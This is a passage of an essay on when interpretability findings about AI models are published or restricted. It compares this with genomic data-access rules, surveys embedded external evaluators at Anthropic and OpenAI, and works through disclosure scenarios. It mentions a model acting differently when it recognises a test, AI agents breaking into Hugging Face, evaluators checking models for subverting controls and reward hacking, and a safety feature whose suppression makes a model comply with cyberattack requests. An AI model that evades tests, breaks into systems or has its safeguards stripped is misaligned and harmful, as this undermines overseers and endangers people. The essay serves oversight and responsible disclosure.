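Here $y_j$ is the share of the person's two DNA copies that have a certain letter, so it is 0, ½ or 1. The letter's frequency is $p_j$ in the general population and $m_j$ in the pool. If the person is in the pool, their DNA pulls $m_j$ very slightly towards $y_j$, so $D_j$ tends to be positive.

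The effect is far too small to see at one position. In a pool of 1,000 people, suppose $D_j$ averages 0.0003 for a member and typically varies by 0.02 from position to position. With 500 independent positions, the average is uncertain by about 0.0009, which hides the effect. With 500,000, the uncertainty falls to about 0.00003, a tenth of the effect. The pool might consist entirely of people with a particular disease, so finding someone in it could reveal their diagnosis.

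The NIH quickly removed the pooled results from public view that August, and the Wellcome Trust restricted similar data. Statisticians then worked out how much a study could release before identification became reliable. In November 2018, ten years after the removal, the NIH judged the risk to be low and made most pooled results public again, but it kept restrictions for studies with sensitive information.

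Researchers still have to apply for access to individual records. A senior researcher describes the planned study and lists the people who will use the data, and an official at their institution signs the request. A data access committee then compares the plan with what participants consented to. Some participants, for instance, allow only cancer research. Approved users promise not to identify anyone or pass the records on, and report to the NIH every year.

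Approval for controlled access can take weeks to months, including the paperwork at the applicant's own institution, and longer for someone who needs data from several places. If three committees each take two months on average and their waiting times vary randomly, the last approval arrives after about 3.7 months. Even so, controlled access has allowed a lot of research. Paltoo and colleagues (2014) counted more than 2,000 investigators who had used dbGaP data and over 900 resulting publications.

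The NIH made its rules stricter in 2025. In January it raised its computer security requirements, which is a burden for small institutions, and in April it barred institutions in China, Russia and several other countries from its controlled data. It also told users not to share generative AI models trained on this data, since a model can reproduce parts of its training data.

The harm in genomics was to participants' privacy, so a committee could compare each request with their consent forms. Features in a language model have no equivalent document. Credentials are also a better guide in genetics. A professor studying diabetes has little reason to identify the participants, whereas the person best qualified to use an insight about training may well work for a competing AI company. The NIH can also order a user to delete a dataset, which wouldn't work for an idea that an engineer has already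 learned.

Two lessons still apply to interpretability. Results that look harmless separately can be revealing when combined, so a project should occasionally assess its database as a whole. Every restriction should also have a review date, or it may last for years after people stop worrying about the danger.

### What companies publish about their own models

Anthropic has published detailed findings about Claude's internals without giving outsiders the means to check them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) describes extracting up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic put a selection of these on a website but did not release the dictionary. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety document published with that model in 2025, reports that the model behaved somewhat worse when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test, which affects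 how much readers should trust the document's other tests.

Similarly, OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 (Gao et al., 2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*). The public could browse some of these features, but the downloadable files were for GPT-2. Google DeepMind releases dictionaries for its open-weight Gemma models but has published mainly error rates for the probes that monitor Gemini.

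Outsiders generally get files for open models and written findings for closed ones. Releasing the dictionaries for closed models would not help much, because outsiders mainly lack a way to run experiments on those models. Remote access could let them run simple replications, but leading companies have recently concentrated on bringing selected assessors in-house.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

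Until recently, outside testers usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses dangers that arise earlier, while the company is training the model or using it internally. Its example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Testing only the final version could not have caught the problem.

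The older contracts also gave companies great control over publication. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors needed written approval before publishing, and the outputs of unreleased models were confidential. The exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was more open. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, got access to several companies' best internal models, but each company still had to approve any of its non-public information in the report.

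In September 2026 the leading companies promised to give outside assessors access similar to an employee's. Anthropic began giving it to METR in October, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six assessors can publish without a company veto. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot make all its safety evidence public because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. The assessors are supposed to examine that evidence and publish their conclusions.

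METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The same evidence would help both the public and Anthropic's competitors, which is the problem of capability spillover. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

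The assessors could also disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers benefit from knowing that informed outsiders disagree with Anthropic, but can't examine most of the evidence themselves.

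OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the company's controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal.

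*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

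Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, describes a narrower agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff will review some of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' written reasoning. The listed terms do not mention weights or activations.

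OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will give the full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and will tell the public which access requests OpenAI refused.

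Goodfire's agreement deals most directly with interpretability. Its researchers will use the company's own platform to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training and to improve alignment. According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the primary audience for this work is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work could still make models safer, but a team that mainly helps a company debug its training is a weak substitute for an independent check.

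Goodfire also has commercial ties to Anthropic, which has invested in it, and to OpenAI, which explored buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Any report Goodfire publishes should disclose these interests, though they don't show that its findings will be biased.

Critics say OpenAI has not kept its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Employees' conversations can reveal problems an assessor would not know to ask about. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.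 Transluce says its own access is not "employee-like", so the critics are right about at least that agreement.

A volunteer project cannot do this work, but it can test the assessors' methods. If an assessor plans to use a probe or dictionary on an unreleased model, volunteers could first measure how often the method fails on open models with planted problems. Readers would then have some basis for trusting a conclusion whose evidence they cannot see.

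### A dictionary for a small open model

A student who trains a feature dictionary for a Gemma model with four billion weights should publish it immediately, because others could train one themselves. If researchers use the model for about 18 months, a six-month review would waste a third of the dictionary's useful life.

The student should still check the example texts beside each feature, because any taken from real conversations may contain names or medical details. The privacy rules from genomics do apply to those texts, and the student can replace them without delaying the rest.

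### A labelled safety feature in a widely used open model

Suppose a volunteer finds a feature in gpt-oss-120b that is active when somebody asks for help with a cyberattack, and suppressing it makes the model comply. Whether to publish the feature depends on the marginal risk, which is how much publication would add to the harm people can already do. To estimate this, a maintainer could test 200 harmful requests on the original model, on a modified copy that people can already download, and on the original with the feature suppressed, and keep the answers private.

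If the downloadable copy complies with 95% of the requests and the model with the feature suppressed complies with 80%, attackers don't need the feature. The volunteer should then publish the label, along with how often the feature misses harmful requests in new texts, so that others know whether it could be used in a monitor.

If the best existing copy complies with only 30%, perhaps because the safeguards had withstood retraining, the volunteer has found a serious weakness. The project should tell the developer and the main companies that host the model, then wait a fixed period, such as 90 days, before publishing so the hosts have time to add filters.

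### An insight that speeds up training

Suppose a volunteer notices that two parts of a model duplicate each other's work, and that a small design change would let the model reach the same perplexity with 10% less computing. This could save a company $100 million on a $1 billion training run. If the change does nothing for safety, both Hobbhahn and Chan's test and Soares's position support keeping it private.

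The volunteer could test the idea on larger models first, because results from small ones often fail to carry over, but a successful test would also make the idea more useful to developers. Unless the finding has a clear safety use, the volunteer should follow Casper's advice and work on something else.

No one person should decide whether to publish. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) described the "unilateralist's curse": when several people can each take a harmful action alone, the one who most underestimates the harm is likely to act. If ten people know about a dangerous idea and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish, there is a 65% chance that at least one will publish it. The project should appoint a small panel with no financial interest in the result, and contributors should agree beforehand to accept its decisions.

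The volunteer can still get credit. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing the document changes the code. By posting the hash in a dated archive, the volunteer can later prove they had the idea by that date without revealing it now. The panel should review its decision after six months and release the work if somebody else has published the idea or a safety use has emerged. Secrecy may delay the idea's spread by only those six months, but in this case the public loses little by waiting.

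### A feature map of an unreleased model

A company that maps the features of an unreleased model decides who sees the result, because nobody else has the weights. Publishing the whole map could expose gaps in the model's defences and reveal details of its design to competitors. But if the company shows the map to nobody, outsiders cannot check any claim that it found no sign of deception.

Assessors inside the company should be able to run their own experiments on the model, because the company's map of its features could leave out the most important one. They could begin by spot-checking the feature labels on texts the company has not seen, and publish the error rate without naming any features. They should also look for goals planted in a practice version of the model, and report how many they missed.

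Transluce's current terms would forbid publishing even these figures before the model is released. This is too strict, because an unreleased model can already cause harm inside the company. Future contracts should let assessors publish a few agreed measurements before release, and a second group should repeat the most important experiments. If the company refuses, the assessors should have the right to say so publicly.
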